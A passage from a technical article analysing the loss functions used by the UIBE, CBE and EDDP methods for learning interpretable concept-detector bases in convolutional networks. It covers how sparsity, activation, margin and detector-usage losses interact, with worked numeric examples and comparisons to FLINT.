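The multiplication has to come after the sigmoid. Scaling the logits or the embeddings instead changes the ratios between the confidences. For instance, multiplying the logits 2, −2 and −3 by 0.35 raises the entropy from 0.77 to 1.46 bits. Anyone who tested the loss that way would wrongly conclude that it responds to scale. Some code also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The entropy can then change slightly when all the outputs are tiny, but this side effect is not a safeguard.

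A sparsity term that stays the same when the outputs are scaled cannot be used to distinguish a basis that detects concepts from one that detects nothing. UIBE's sparsity loss is such a term, and so is any measure that meets Hurley and Rickard's scaling criterion, including the Gini index and the Hoyer measure. EDDP's version, the focal sparsity loss, has the same weakness. It replaces the plain average over patches with a weighted one, so that patches with many active detectors count for more, but Doumanoglou and colleagues compute the weights from the normalised outputs as well. With both sharpening exponents set to 2, the patch in the first table has a weight of 0.10 before and after the scaling, whereas a patch with two equally active detectors has a weight of 0.75. An unassigned patch with one relatively strong detector therefore gets little weight.

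To discourage patches with no detection, the objective needs at least one term that gets worse when the confidences shrink, with enough weight to outweigh any term that improves. An L1 penalty would favour the patch with no detection, because the L1 norm of the example's confidences falls from 1.00 to 0.35.

The test does not measure how good a particular basis is. A sigmoid's output is always below 1, so multiplying it by 0.5 or less leaves every patch unassigned, however well the basis detected concepts before. The number of assignments lost at 0.35 is therefore uninformative, and only the behaviour of the loss matters. The test also does not show that training would reach the scaled outputs, since no single parameter produces them. To test a change that gradient descent can make, one can repeat steps 3 to 5 after raising the bias. A loss that passes both versions may still lead to confident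 detectors for the wrong concept, or for one that the network does not use.

### Checking a trained basis

Checking a trained basis for this fault requires its raw confidences over a whole dataset. The most direct check is a histogram of each patch's highest confidence, $\max_i y_{p,i}$. In a good basis, most of these values are close to 1. If the bias is too high, they cluster below 0.5. A peak just above 0.5 is harder to interpret, because those patches count as assigned even though their detectors are almost undecided. UIBE defines an assigned patch as one with a confidence *well* above 0.5.

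Two averages summarise the assignments. Doumanoglou and colleagues introduced them in the EDDP paper for describing a basis as a set of clusters, one for each detector:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathbf{1}(\max_i y_{p,i} > 0.5)\big], \qquad \text{redundancy} = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}(y_{p,i} > 0.5)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of patches assigned a concept, and redundancy is the average number of detectors that fire on a patch, including patches where none fire. Both use raw confidences, so both fall to zero when a rising bias stops the detectors from firing.

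Redundancy is hard to interpret without coverage. Suppose there are 100 patches and four detectors. Redundancy is 1 if each detector fires on its own 25 patches, if a single detector fires on all 100, or if two detectors fire on the same 50 and none fire on the other 50. Coverage is 0.5 in the last case and 1 in the first two, so it distinguishes the last case but can't tell the first two apart.

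Dividing redundancy by coverage gives the average number of detectors among patches that have at least one. For the natural basis of ResNet18, redundancy is 1.79 detectors per patch and coverage is 0.49, so about half of the patches have no detectors and the rest have 3.7 on average. Subtracting coverage from redundancy gives an upper limit on the share of patches with two or more detectors. For EDDP on the same network, this limit is $1.28 - 0.86 = 0.42$. Since 86% of patches have at least one detector, at least 44% have exactly one.

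The EDDP paper is only partly right to treat lower redundancy as better. Many patches really do show several concepts, as with the leg of the black cat, so a redundancy close to 1 may mean that the basis misses correct labels. The paper compares EDDP with detectors learned from human labels by Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which have a redundancy of 3.08 and a coverage of 0.95. These detectors find far more of the labelled patches at about the same precision, with an average recall of 0.60 against EDDP's 0.20. Doumanoglou and colleagues themselves suggest that EDDP's strict sparsity objective may explain its low recall.

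### Sweeping the threshold

Coverage depends on the threshold of 0.5, and plotting it for thresholds from, say, 0.01 to 0.99 would show how much. If the curve is nearly flat around 0.5, few detector outputs fall near the threshold and its exact value hardly matters. If the curve is steep there, a small change in the threshold would change coverage a lot.

The margin $M$ affects how steep the curve is. Requiring a confidence above $\tau$ instead of 0.5 moves a UIBE detector's boundary by $M \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ standard deviations. For $\tau = 0.9$, this shift is about $2.2M$, or 0.66 standard deviations when $M = 0.3$. With the initial $M$ of 4, it would be 8.8 standard deviations, and hardly any patch would pass.

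A threshold sweep can also help distinguish a badly placed bias from bad directions. In the example where all the logits fell by 5, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.0067$ restores the original assignments exactly, which shows that the directions were sound. A lower threshold raises the coverage of any basis, though, so one should also check redundancy. The directions separate the patches well if coverage recovers while most patches still have only one or two detectors, but not if ten detectors fire on each patch by that point.

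The sweep has to work differently for directions without a learned bias, such as the natural basis and PCA. For these, Doumanoglou and colleagues set thresholds so that each detector fires on a fixed share of patches. This largely determines the redundancy in advance, so the measured value reveals very little about the directions themselves. For the natural basis, the share is 0.5%. Inception-v3, another convolutional network, has 2,048 channels in the layer they studied, so the redundancy should be about $2{,}048 \times 0.005 = 10.2$, and they measured 10.29.

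For PCA, the paper reports a share of 20%, which would imply a redundancy of about 410 on the same layer. The measured redundancy is 42.35, which fits a share of 2% much better, so the 20% is probably an error. Either way, PCA's detectors have a more lenient threshold than the natural basis's, which explains at least part of PCA's higher coverage in the earlier comparison on ResNet18. A fair comparison would use the same share for both bases and test a range of values.

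Evaluations that only rank patches cannot detect the fault. Raising a detector's bias lowers its confidence on every patch but leaves their order unchanged, so the patches that activate it most may still look coherent to someone who inspects them to guess the concept. The top-0.5% rule from *Network Dissection* is also unaffected by the bias, because it derives a new threshold from the ranking. Applied to a basis whose detectors never fire, it would produce the same masks and IoU scores as for a working basis with the same directions.

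UIBE's evaluation avoids this by using the learned biases instead. A detector that never fires has an empty mask and an IoU of 0 with every concept, so a basis made up only of such detectors would score 0 on both S1 and S2.

An experiment in the EDDP paper shows that a ranking metric can stay the same while precision and recall change substantially. Doumanoglou and colleagues kept EDDP's directions but used labels to choose new thresholds. Average recall rose from 0.20 to 0.43, and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.60. Average precision was 0.47 both times because it depends only on the ranking.

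### Telling related faults apart

Coverage and redundancy are averages over patches, so they can look perfect even when the detectors divide the patches very badly. UIBE points out that every patch could be assigned to a single detector. Coverage and redundancy would then both be exactly 1, every patch would have a top confidence near 1, and the entropy would be close to 0. The other 511 detectors would be useless, and their inactivity would make sparsity easier to achieve. Finding this problem requires counting the patches assigned to each detector.

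| Fault | Highest confidence per patch | Coverage | Redundancy | Patches per detector | Sparsity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned patches | below 0.5 on many patches | low | usually low | few for most detectors | can be low |
| Patches with many detectors | often near 1 | can be high | far above coverage | can look normal | high |
| Unused detectors | can be near 1 | can be high | can look normal | almost none for some detectors | can be low |
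| Overused detectors | can be near 1 | often high | can be close to 1 | very many for a few detectors | can be low |

The sparsity loss penalises patches where many detectors fire, and only these patches reliably raise it. The other faults need their own loss terms, and UIBE and EDDP add penalties for detectors that fire too rarely or too often.

The faults also overlap, because if no patch is assigned, every detector is unused. It therefore makes sense to check coverage before counting patches per detector. When coverage is high, a detector with no patches suggests a problem with that detector or with how the basis divides the data. When coverage is near zero, the more likely cause is a bias that is too high for all detectors.

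How many patches are too few or too many depends on the dataset. For ResNet18 and VGG16, Doumanoglou and colleagues set the limits at 400 and 50,000 patches per detector, based on the statistics of Broden. But a detector for a rare object may be accurate even if it fires on fewer than 400 patches, and one for "sky" may correctly fire on more than 50,000.

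## Making the strongest detector confident

UIBE's remedy for bases that look sparse but detect nothing is a second term, the *maximum activation loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}^{ma} = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[-\sum_i q_{p,i}\,\log_2 y_{p,i}\Big].$$

This loss is the sparsity loss with the raw confidence $y$ in place of the normalised output $q$ inside the logarithm. The quantity $-\log_2 y$ is 0 for a confidence of 1 and 1 bit for a confidence of 0.5, and it grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. The normalised outputs act as weights, so a detector with 95% of a patch's output has 95% of the weight in that patch's loss.

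### How scale enters the loss

Write $T_p = \sum_j y_{p,j}$ for the sum of a patch's confidences. Each raw confidence is then $y_{p,i} = q_{p,i}\,T_p$, and because the normalised outputs add up to 1, the loss for one patch splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_{p,i}\log_2 y_{p,i} = H_p - \log_2 T_p.$$

The first part is the entropy that the sparsity loss already contains. The second part rewards a large total, which restores the scale that the normalisation removed. Multiplying all confidences by a constant $c$ does not change $H_p$ but adds $-\log_2 c$ to the loss. The factor of 0.35 in the rescaling test therefore adds 1.51 bits, which raises the example patch's loss from 0.335 to 1.85 bits.

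The loss also changes as the bias rises. The table uses the earlier patch, whose logits start at 2, −2 and −3. The last column is the weighted sum of the two losses, with the weights from the UIBE experiments (2 for sparsity and 5 for activation).

| Logits lowered by | Top confidence | Entropy (bits) | Activation loss (bits) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 5.05 |
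| 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.24 | 6.85 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 2.08 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 4.55 | 23.2 |

Entropy is lowest in the last row, but the activation loss is higher there (4.55 against 0.70), so the weighted sum is lowest where the patch still has a detection.

The derivative shows why the bias can no longer rise for ever. With $\beta = b/M$ and $\bar y_p = \sum_i q_{p,i}\,y_{p,i}$ as before,

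$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}^{ma}_p}{d\beta} = \frac{dH_p}{d\beta} + \frac{1 - \bar y_p}{\ln 2}.$$

As the confidences shrink, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$. Each further unit of bias then adds about 1.44 bits to the loss and barely improves the entropy term. Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the logarithm because it gives a strong gradient when the top confidence is far below 0.5. A squared penalty such as $(1-y)^2$ would not work as well, because its gradient with respect to the logit has size $2y(1-y)^2$, which vanishes for the detectors whose confidence must rise the most.

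### Why the entropy term has to stay

The activation loss contains the entropy, but it can't replace the sparsity loss because the total cancels the entropy when detectors are fully confident. If $k$ detectors have a confidence of 1 and the rest have 0, the entropy is $\log_2 k$, the total is $k$, and the loss is $\log_2 k - \log_2 k = 0$. A patch therefore gets a perfect score whether one detector or all 512 fire with full confidence.

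Used alone, the activation loss would have a trivial solution in which the bias falls until everything fires, because it penalizes only positives with too little confidence. An ordinary logistic classifier avoids this because its loss also penalizes negatives with too much confidence.

With UIBE's weights, the penalty for $k$ detectors at 1 is $2\log_2 k + 5 \times 0 = 2\log_2 k$. That is 0 for one detector, 2 for two, 3.17 for three and 18 for all 512. The penalty is still lowest for a single detector, so the patch on the red car's door is still penalized by 2 for having both of its correct labels. The activation weight has no effect on this penalty.

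Small examples are misleading here because firing every detector adds little to the weighted sum when there are only a few. In the table above, lowering the bias until all three detectors reach 1 would bring the sum down to 3.17, which is less than in any of the rows.

The two losses together also penalise intermediate confidence more than high confidence. Suppose one detector has confidence 1 and a second has confidence $y$. The weighted sum is 0 at $y = 0$, climbs to about 3.6 near $y = 0.37$ and falls back to 2 at $y = 1$. Gradient descent on the confidences would therefore push the second detector down to 0 if it starts below 0.37 and up to 1 if it starts above. Two correct labels can survive training if both start with fairly high confidence, even though dropping one would give a lower loss. This matches the EDDP paper, in which Doumanoglou and colleagues say that the activation loss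 pushes patches towards all-or-nothing membership of each concept.

UIBE bases its heavier activation weight on experience. The CBE paper offers slightly better evidence, because Doumanoglou and colleagues ran an automatic search there, varying both loss weights between 1 and 10 to find the highest S2 on held-out images.

| Setting | Sparsity weight | Activation weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
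| UIBE, all networks | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| CBE search, ResNet18 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| CBE search, VGG16 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 1.8 |

The activation weight was higher both times, but only slightly on ResNet18. I wouldn't read much into the exact ratios, since the search used 100 trials to tune five settings at once. The search also needed labels to compute S2, and someone applying the method to unlabelled medical scans wouldn't have any.

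### Weak detectors in a large basis

In the CBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues describe the loss as driving the most dominant detector towards 1. The formula does this only loosely because it averages over all detectors, and in a large basis the weak ones can outweigh the strong one.

On one patch, the earlier basis of 512 detectors has one logit at 4 and the other 511 at −5. The strong detector accounts for only 22% of the patch's output, so nearly all of the 5.6-bit activation loss comes from the weak ones. Lowering every logit by 5 reduces this loss to 2.9 bits, even though it removes the detection. Both losses are lower on this patch without the detection.

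With UIBE's weights, the best shift for this patch is about 4, which leaves the strong detector at 0.49, just below the 0.5 needed for a detection. A penalty of $-\log_2$ on the top confidence alone, with the same weight of 5, would leave the detector at about 0.69. The activation loss therefore limits how far the bias can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that any detector passes the threshold.

This patch needs a wider gap between the strong logit and the weak ones. If all the logits double, to 8 and −10, the activation loss falls to 0.33 bits and the top confidence exceeds 0.999. Better directions can widen the gap, but a steeper sigmoid can too.

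### Steeper sigmoids and the margin

Halving UIBE's margin $M$ doubles every logit. This moves confidences above 0.5 towards 1 and those below 0.5 towards 0, but doesn't change the directions or the decision boundaries. Both losses can therefore improve on any patch that already has a detection, even though its detections stay the same.

The effect is largest for borderline patches. A projection 0.05 standard deviations above the bias gives a confidence of 0.52 when $M = 0.5$ and 0.99 when $M = 0.01$. In the second case, a histogram of top confidences would look excellent even though the patches are still right beside the boundary.

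The $1/M$ term in UIBE's objective, called the *maximum margin loss* and given a weight of 0.5, opposes this. It comes from support vector machines, which are classifiers trained to have the widest possible empty band around their boundary. Here the band is the region of intermediate confidence. A detector's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over $2M\ln 9 \approx 4.4M$ standard deviations, so a small $M$ means a narrow band and a high loss.

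The next table uses standardised projections of 3, 1 and 0.5 with $b = 2$, which give the same logits as before (2, −2 and −3) when $M = 0.5$.

| $M$ | Top confidence | Sparsity and activation, weighted | Margin loss, weighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 8.11 | 0.5 | 8.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 5.05 | 1.0 | 6.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 2.0 | 3.06 |
| 0.125 | 0.9997 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 4.03 |

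On this patch, the total loss is lowest at $M = 0.25$ among these four values. Without the margin loss, the smallest $M$ would always give the lowest total. Raising the activation weight favours a smaller $M$, so a larger weight may only make the sigmoid steeper.

Tuning can't completely remove the conflict between confidence and margin. A detector reaches a confidence of 0.95 only if the projection exceeds the bias by $M\ln 19 \approx 2.9M$ standard deviations, which is 0.9 standard deviations for $M = 0.3$ and 2.9 for $M = 1$. Directions that separate a group of patches very clearly can satisfy both losses, which is the outcome the researchers want. Where no such direction exists, one of the losses is left unsatisfied. The EDDP paper acknowledges this conflict.

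In the UIBE paper, raising the margin weight from 0.5 to 1.5 barely changed S1 or S2 on ResNet18 or VGG16. However, those runs left out the loss that keeps detectors from becoming inactive, so they are weak evidence about the full method.

EDDP gives each detector its own margin $M_i$ and caps the average of $1/M_i$ at a target value, so a lower target means wider margins. On EfficientNet, lowering the target from 5 to 4 improved the unconstrained variant's S2 from 16.5 to 23.0 and its S1 from 31.4 to 37.5, while coverage stayed at 0.85. Wider margins slightly hurt ResNet18, where S1 fell from 48.8 to 45.9 and S2 remained near 32 for targets of 4, 5 and 6.

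### Patches without a clear concept

The activation loss assumes that every patch should belong to at least one concept, as the UIBE paper states explicitly. This assumption is doubtful for blurred backgrounds and for patches that straddle the border between two objects.

Suppose a patch of blurred pavement gets confidences of 0.30 for "sky", 0.10 for "wall" and 0.05 for "water". All three values correctly indicate that the concept is probably absent, but the activation loss is 2.4 bits. Under UIBE's weights, gradient descent on the confidences would raise "sky" steeply, raise "wall" slightly and lower "water". A confident false detection of sky would bring the loss to zero.

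The loss behaves this way because it has the form of a cross-entropy that uses the detectors' own normalised outputs as the labels. It reinforces whichever output is already largest, without distinguishing low-confidence guesses that are correct from those that are wrong.

Difficult patches also have a disproportionate influence on the average loss. If 90 clear patches have a loss of 0.1 bits each and 10 ambiguous ones have 4.55, the ambiguous patches account for 83% of the total. Training can reduce their loss by lowering the shared bias, which makes every detector fire more readily on all the other patches. It can also turn some directions towards the background instead of the concepts they would otherwise have captured. Capping the loss of each patch would reduce this influence, but none of the three papers does this.

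EDDP's results on ResNet18 suggest that the damage is limited there, since a precision of about 0.8 would be unlikely if many detections were forced. Detectors trained on human labels also have high coverage, which suggests that most patches in Broden do contain something a linear detector can find. The assumption would be riskier for images with large empty areas.

EDDP also applies the activation loss less strictly than UIBE. It requires only that the average loss stay below 0.8 bits, which is the loss of a patch whose single active detector has a confidence of 0.57. Once the average is below that cap, the constraint has no further effect, so some patches can remain without a concept.

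### The missing ablation

The case for the activation loss is mostly mathematical, because none of the three papers tests a basis without it. The UIBE ablations vary the margin weight and the settings of the inactive classifier loss. The CBE search includes no activation weight below 1, and the EDDP ablations on real networks all use the same 0.8-bit cap. The three papers also share a lead author, so they aren't independent tests.

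The argument about the bias could be tested by setting the activation weight to zero, retraining, and measuring coverage. If the argument is right, coverage should fall while the sparsity loss improves. However, the inactive classifier loss also gets worse when raw confidences shrink, so it might keep the detectors firing by itself. Separating the two effects would require training with each loss removed separately and then with both removed.

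## Detectors that never fire or fire too often

The sparsity and maximum activation losses both score one patch at a time, and neither depends on which detector fires. Both would therefore be close to 0 in the case described earlier, where one detector fires on every patch and the others never fire. Doumanoglou and colleagues added another loss in the UIBE paper to prevent this.

A high enough shared bias in UIBE rules out that extreme. At $b = 2$, for example, no detector can fire on more than a fifth of the patches. But five detectors could still each fire on a different fifth while the other 507 never fire. Coverage and redundancy would both be 1, even though the basis would sort all of Broden's concepts into only five groups.

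### A minimum share for every detector

The *inactive classifier loss* penalises detectors that fire on too few patches:

$$\mathcal{L}^{ic} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\frac{1}{\nu_i}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nu_i - \mathbb{E}_p[y_{p,i}^{\gamma}]\big)\Big].$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the minimum share of patches on which detector $i$ should fire, and $\mathbb{E}_p[y_{p,i}^{\gamma}]$ is roughly the share on which it does. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so a detector above its minimum adds nothing to the loss. A detector below its minimum adds its relative shortfall, up to 1 if it never fires. The basis with five active detectors would have a loss of $507/512 \approx 0.99$, or about 4.95 when multiplied by UIBE's weight of 5.

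UIBE originally allowed the minimum to differ between groups of detectors. With 512 detectors in two equal groups, weighted 1 to 2, and a total share of 0.7, the minimum is 0.09% of patches in one group and 0.18% in the other. Grouping made little difference. A single group scored slightly better on ResNet18, and four groups scored slightly better on VGG16.

In the CBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore dropped the groups and gave every detector the same minimum, $\nu = \tau / I$, where $\tau$ is a share of the whole dataset and $I$ is the number of detectors. The next table shows the effect for 512 detectors. The patch counts assume that each of Broden's roughly 63,000 images gives 49 patches, about 3.1 million in total. The last column shows the most one detector could take if exactly one detector fired on each patch, with full confidence.

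| $\tau$ | Minimum share per detector | Minimum number of patches | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.059% | 1,800 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.098% | 3,000 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.137% | 4,200 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.176% | 5,400 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.195% | 6,000 | 0.2% |

A high minimum therefore also limits how many patches each detector can take, because it reserves some for the others. At $\tau = 1$, detectors that don't overlap must all take equal shares, even though sky fills far more of a typical photograph than wheels do. Overlaps relax this limit, but the sparsity loss discourages them.

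CBE's automatic search over $\tau$ between 0.5 and 1 selected 0.9 for ResNet18 and 0.95 for VGG16. Such high values are surprising for concepts that differ so much in frequency. The search may have favoured them because it maximised S2, which counts distinct names, and a detector has to fire before it can be given a name.

### The sharpening exponent

The exponent $\gamma$ (2.5 in the UIBE experiments that use this loss) makes the average closer to a count of confident detections. It turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.88, 0.5 into 0.18 and 0.1 into 0.003. Without it, a detector could output 0.002 on every patch and meet the minimum for $\tau = 0.9$ without ever firing. With it, the constant output would have to be about 0.08. The formula still allows this, but the sparsity loss penalizes it, since 512 detectors with equal outputs have the maximum entropy of 9 bits.

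Because the loss uses raw confidences, the rescaling test can change it. Multiplying all confidences by 0.35 multiplies the average by $0.35^{2.5} \approx 0.07$, so the loss for a detector at its minimum rises from 0 to 0.93, but a detector whose average started at 14 times its minimum would still have a loss of 0.

The inactive classifier loss cannot replace the maximum activation loss. Suppose all 512 detectors fire on the same 0.176% of patches and on nothing else. Every detector meets its minimum for $\tau = 0.9$, yet 99.8% of patches have no concept. The overlap barely raises the sparsity loss, because 9 bits on so few patches add only 0.016 bits to the average. Only the activation loss strongly penalises this basis. The CBE paper describes $\tau$ as implicitly controlling how many patches the basis explains, which is true only if the detectors mostly fire on different patches.

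The exponent also makes the loss much better at keeping detectors active than at reviving idle ones, because the gradient with respect to a detector's logit is proportional to $y^{\gamma}(1-y)$, which is almost 9,000 times smaller at a confidence of 0.01 than at 0.5. UIBE's flat initial sigmoid helps because it gives a confidence of 0.47 at the mean, which is about 0.15 when raised to the power 2.5, more than 80 times the minimum. The loss is therefore zero at first and starts to matter only as training pushes confidences down.

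### UIBE without the loss

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the inactive classifier loss by setting its weight to 0 and training bases for ResNet18 and VGG16 at three margin weights. All six bases scored well below the natural basis on S1. On S2, they scored slightly better than the natural basis for ResNet18 and worse for VGG16. With the loss restored, the learned bases scored well above the natural basis on S1 for both networks. S2 improved clearly on ResNet18 and was about level with the natural basis's score on VGG16. Larger values of $\tau$ raised S1 on VGG16 but had less effect on ResNet18.

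The drop in S1 is strong evidence that UIBE needs some control over how often detectors fire. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the directions, because every idle detector contributes 0 to S1 even if the others are excellent. S2 ignores duplicates, so it falls much less when duplicate detectors go idle, which fits the milder S2 results.

The comparison also favours the natural basis, because the top-0.5% rule makes every channel fire on 0.5% of positions. That is nearly three times the minimum for $\tau = 0.9$, so the natural basis cannot contain idle detectors. Applying the same rule to the directions learned without the loss would show whether they were poor directions or only had thresholds set too high.

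### Balancing use through entropy

Discriminative clustering, which trains a classifier to sort unlabelled examples into groups, has long faced the same problem. The classifier gives each example $x$ a list of cluster probabilities $q(x)$ that add up to 1. If it minimised only the entropy of each list, it could put everything in one cluster. The usual remedy is to maximise the difference between two entropies:

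$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_x[q(x)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(q(x))\big].$$

The first term is high when the examples are spread evenly over the clusters, and the second is low when each assignment is confident. Their difference is the mutual information between examples and clusters, which measures how much knowing the example reduces uncertainty about its cluster. With four clusters, the score is 0 bits if every example confidently goes to the same cluster ($0 - 0$) or if every example is split equally between all four ($2 - 2$). It reaches 2 bits only if the assignments are confident and the clusters are equally large.

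Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, used a similar pair of terms for visual concepts. Their method, FLINT, trains an image classifier together with a smaller network that explains it. The smaller network computes a few dozen non-negative numbers, called attributes, from the outputs of some of the classifier's hidden layers, and a linear layer uses them to predict the classifier's output. FLINT minimises the entropy of the attributes for each image and maximises the entropy of their average over a batch. Parekh and colleagues call these goals conciseness and diversity.

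FLINT turns attributes into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each value before dividing by the total. The entropy of these probabilities falls when strong attributes grow, but it doesn't change when all attributes rise by the same amount. For example, attributes of 2, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 0.96 bits. Multiplying them by 3 lowers it to 0.05, while adding 5 to each leaves it at 0.96. Parekh and colleagues found that failing to control the attributes' magnitude often led to poor optimisation, so they added an L1 penalty to keep the attributes small. UIBE needs the opposite correction, because its normalised outputs can look sparse when every confidence is too low.

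FLINT also takes the softmax of the average attributes, not the average of the softmaxes, so the difference between its two entropies isn't a mutual information. If two attributes are both 0 on one image and are 10 and 0 on another, their averages are 5 and 0. The softmax of those averages has an entropy of 0.06 bits, whereas the entropies for the two images average 0.5 bits. A few very strong activations can therefore dominate the diversity term, which is another reason to limit magnitudes.

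| Method | For each example | Across examples | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative clustering | low entropy | high entropy of average use | fixed, since probabilities add up to 1 |
| FLINT | low entropy | high entropy of average attributes | L1 penalty keeps attributes small |
| UIBE and CBE | low entropy | minimum use for each detector | activation loss raises the strongest confidences |

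Maximizing average entropy and requiring a minimum share favour different bases. Suppose one of 512 detectors takes 10.2% of patches and each of the others takes exactly the minimum for $\tau = 0.9$. UIBE's inactive classifier loss is then 0, but the entropy of average use is 8.56 bits, 0.44 below its maximum, so an entropy term would keep pushing towards equal shares.

One idle detector out of 512 lowers the entropy of average use by only 0.003 bits if the other 511 are used equally. In a large basis, a few detectors could therefore stay idle with almost no penalty from an entropy term. The inactive classifier loss also adds only 0.002 for one idle detector before weighting, but it grows in direct proportion to the number of idle detectors.

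For ten classes of QuickDraw, a collection of simple sketches, Parekh and colleagues compared FLINT with a version that used only the L1 penalty. Adding the entropy terms reduced the number of attributes in a typical explanation by about one, and only slightly reduced how often the smaller network predicted the same class as the classifier. At the L1 strength they chose, the two networks agreed on 90.8% of images with the entropy terms and 91.2% without. Raising the L1 strength from 3 to 5 reduced agreement much more, to 82.9% with the entropy terms and 84.2% without.

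Neither entropy term rules out a less obvious failure, in which each class gets its own attribute. Each image has one active attribute, and with ten equally common classes the entropy of average attribute use is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, out of a maximum of 4.6 for FLINT's 24 attributes. The attributes look concise and fairly diverse but only repeat the class labels. This happened when Parekh and colleagues used the output of the last convolutional block of their ResNet. They found the problem hard to fix by tuning, so they switched to the two preceding blocks and kept the weight on the entropy terms low.

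UIBE also usually works on a network's last convolutional layer, so it could fail in a similar way. The risk is somewhat lower because UIBE assigns patches rather than whole images and doesn't train its detectors to predict the class. But the inactive classifier loss alone could not reveal the problem, since a detector for a common class would easily meet the loss's minimum.

### Limiting detectors that fire too often

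EDDP removes two restrictions that UIBE and CBE share. Its directions don't have to be orthogonal, so related concepts such as "car" and "car door" can have similar directions. It also stops standardising the projections and gives each detector its own bias and margin. In principle, the basis could have more detectors than the layer has channels, although the experiments don't test this.

The old restrictions also prevented some bad solutions. A high shared bias caps each detector's share, but this cap disappears when each detector can set its own threshold in the original space. Orthogonality keeps two detectors from learning the same direction, and without it only the losses discourage duplicates.

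Doumanoglou and colleagues reduce the risk by training in stages. They first learn an orthogonal, standardised basis using mostly CBE's settings, then remove the restrictions, add new losses and continue training. On ResNet18, the first stage takes 500 passes over the data and the second takes 2,500. Because the unrestricted directions start from a fairly sensible basis, the results don't show whether the same losses would work from a random start.

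The *excessively active classifier loss* sets a maximum share $\rho$ for each detector:

$$\mathcal{L}^{eac}_i = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[y_{p,i}^{\gamma}] - \rho\big).$$

This is 0 up to the maximum and reaches 1 if the detector fires with full confidence on every patch. Averaging it over detectors would hide the fault, since one such detector among 512 would contribute only 0.002. EDDP instead combines the individual losses with a smooth approximation to the maximum, which weights each value by its own square:

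$$R(\zeta) = \frac{\sum_k \zeta_k^{3}}{\sum_k \zeta_k^{2}}.$$

If one detector has a loss of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is 1. For losses of 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.18, so it depends mostly on the worst detector but the other still has some influence.

On ResNet18, the limits of 400 and 50,000 patches are about 0.013% and 1.6% of the 3.1 million patches, while an equal share would be about 6,000. The limits let detectors differ in frequency by a factor of up to 125, which suits real concepts better than CBE's near-equal shares. But the lower minimum makes a separate maximum necessary. A minimum of 400 is equivalent to $\tau \approx 0.07$, which by itself would let one detector take 93% of the patches in a basis without overlaps.

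With the maximum in place, at least 62 detectors must be active to cover the whole dataset. But a very common concept such as "sky" may not fit into one detector. The basis would then either miss some of the sky or divide it among several detectors, which leaves fewer detectors for other concepts.

### Extra weight for crowded patches

The extra weight that EDDP's *focal sparsity loss* gives to patches with many active detectors comes from the factor $\theta_p$:

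$$\mathcal{L}^{fs} = \frac{\sum_p \theta_p H_p}{\sum_p \theta_p}, \qquad \theta_p = 1 - R(q_p)^2.$$

For a patch with $k$ equally active detectors, $R(q_p)$ is $1/k$, so the weight is 0 for one detector, 0.75 for two and 0.94 for four. In an unweighted average, many easy patches can mask a few difficult ones. If 90 patches have one active detector each and 10 have four equally active detectors, the unweighted average entropy is 0.2 bits, but the focal sparsity loss is 2 bits because the patches with one detector have zero weight.

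Because the loss is divided by the total weight, reducing a patch from two active detectors to one can increase it. The EDDP paper doesn't discuss this effect, but it follows from the formula. If one of the 10 crowded patches goes from four active detectors to two, the loss falls from 2 to 1.92 bits. If the same patch then goes from two detectors to one, its weight drops to 0 and the loss rises back to 2. This happens because a patch with two detectors lowers the weighted average as long as other patches are more crowded.

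This could be an advantage for patches with two correct labels, such as "car" and "red", which the original sparsity loss always penalises. It also means the focal version does not necessarily give a sparser basis. How much this matters in training depends on whether the gradient also passes through the weights. If the code treats them as constants, each step still pushes every patch towards fewer active detectors.

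### Targets in place of weights

UIBE sums its losses with fixed weights, but some of the losses conflict, and the best compromise may differ between networks. The weights also control the detectors only indirectly, since nobody can tell from an activation weight of 5 how confident the detectors will be.

Doumanoglou and colleagues replaced most of the weights with target values. For ResNet18, leaving aside the terms that concern the network's predictions and the encoding directions, the problem becomes

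$$\min \mathcal{L}^{fs} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}^{ma} \le 0.8,\quad \mathcal{L}^{ic} \le 0,\quad \mathcal{L}^{mm} \le 5,\quad \mathcal{L}^{eac} \le 0.$$

The targets are easier to interpret than weights. The two losses on detector use cannot be negative, so a target of 0 means every detector must stay between the minimum and the maximum.

To enforce the targets, EDDP uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard technique for optimisation with constraints. In its usual form, each constraint $\mathcal{L} \le \tau$ has a multiplier $m$, which starts at 0, and adds a penalty whose gradient is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ times

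$$\max\big(0,\; m + c\,(\mathcal{L} - \tau)\big),$$

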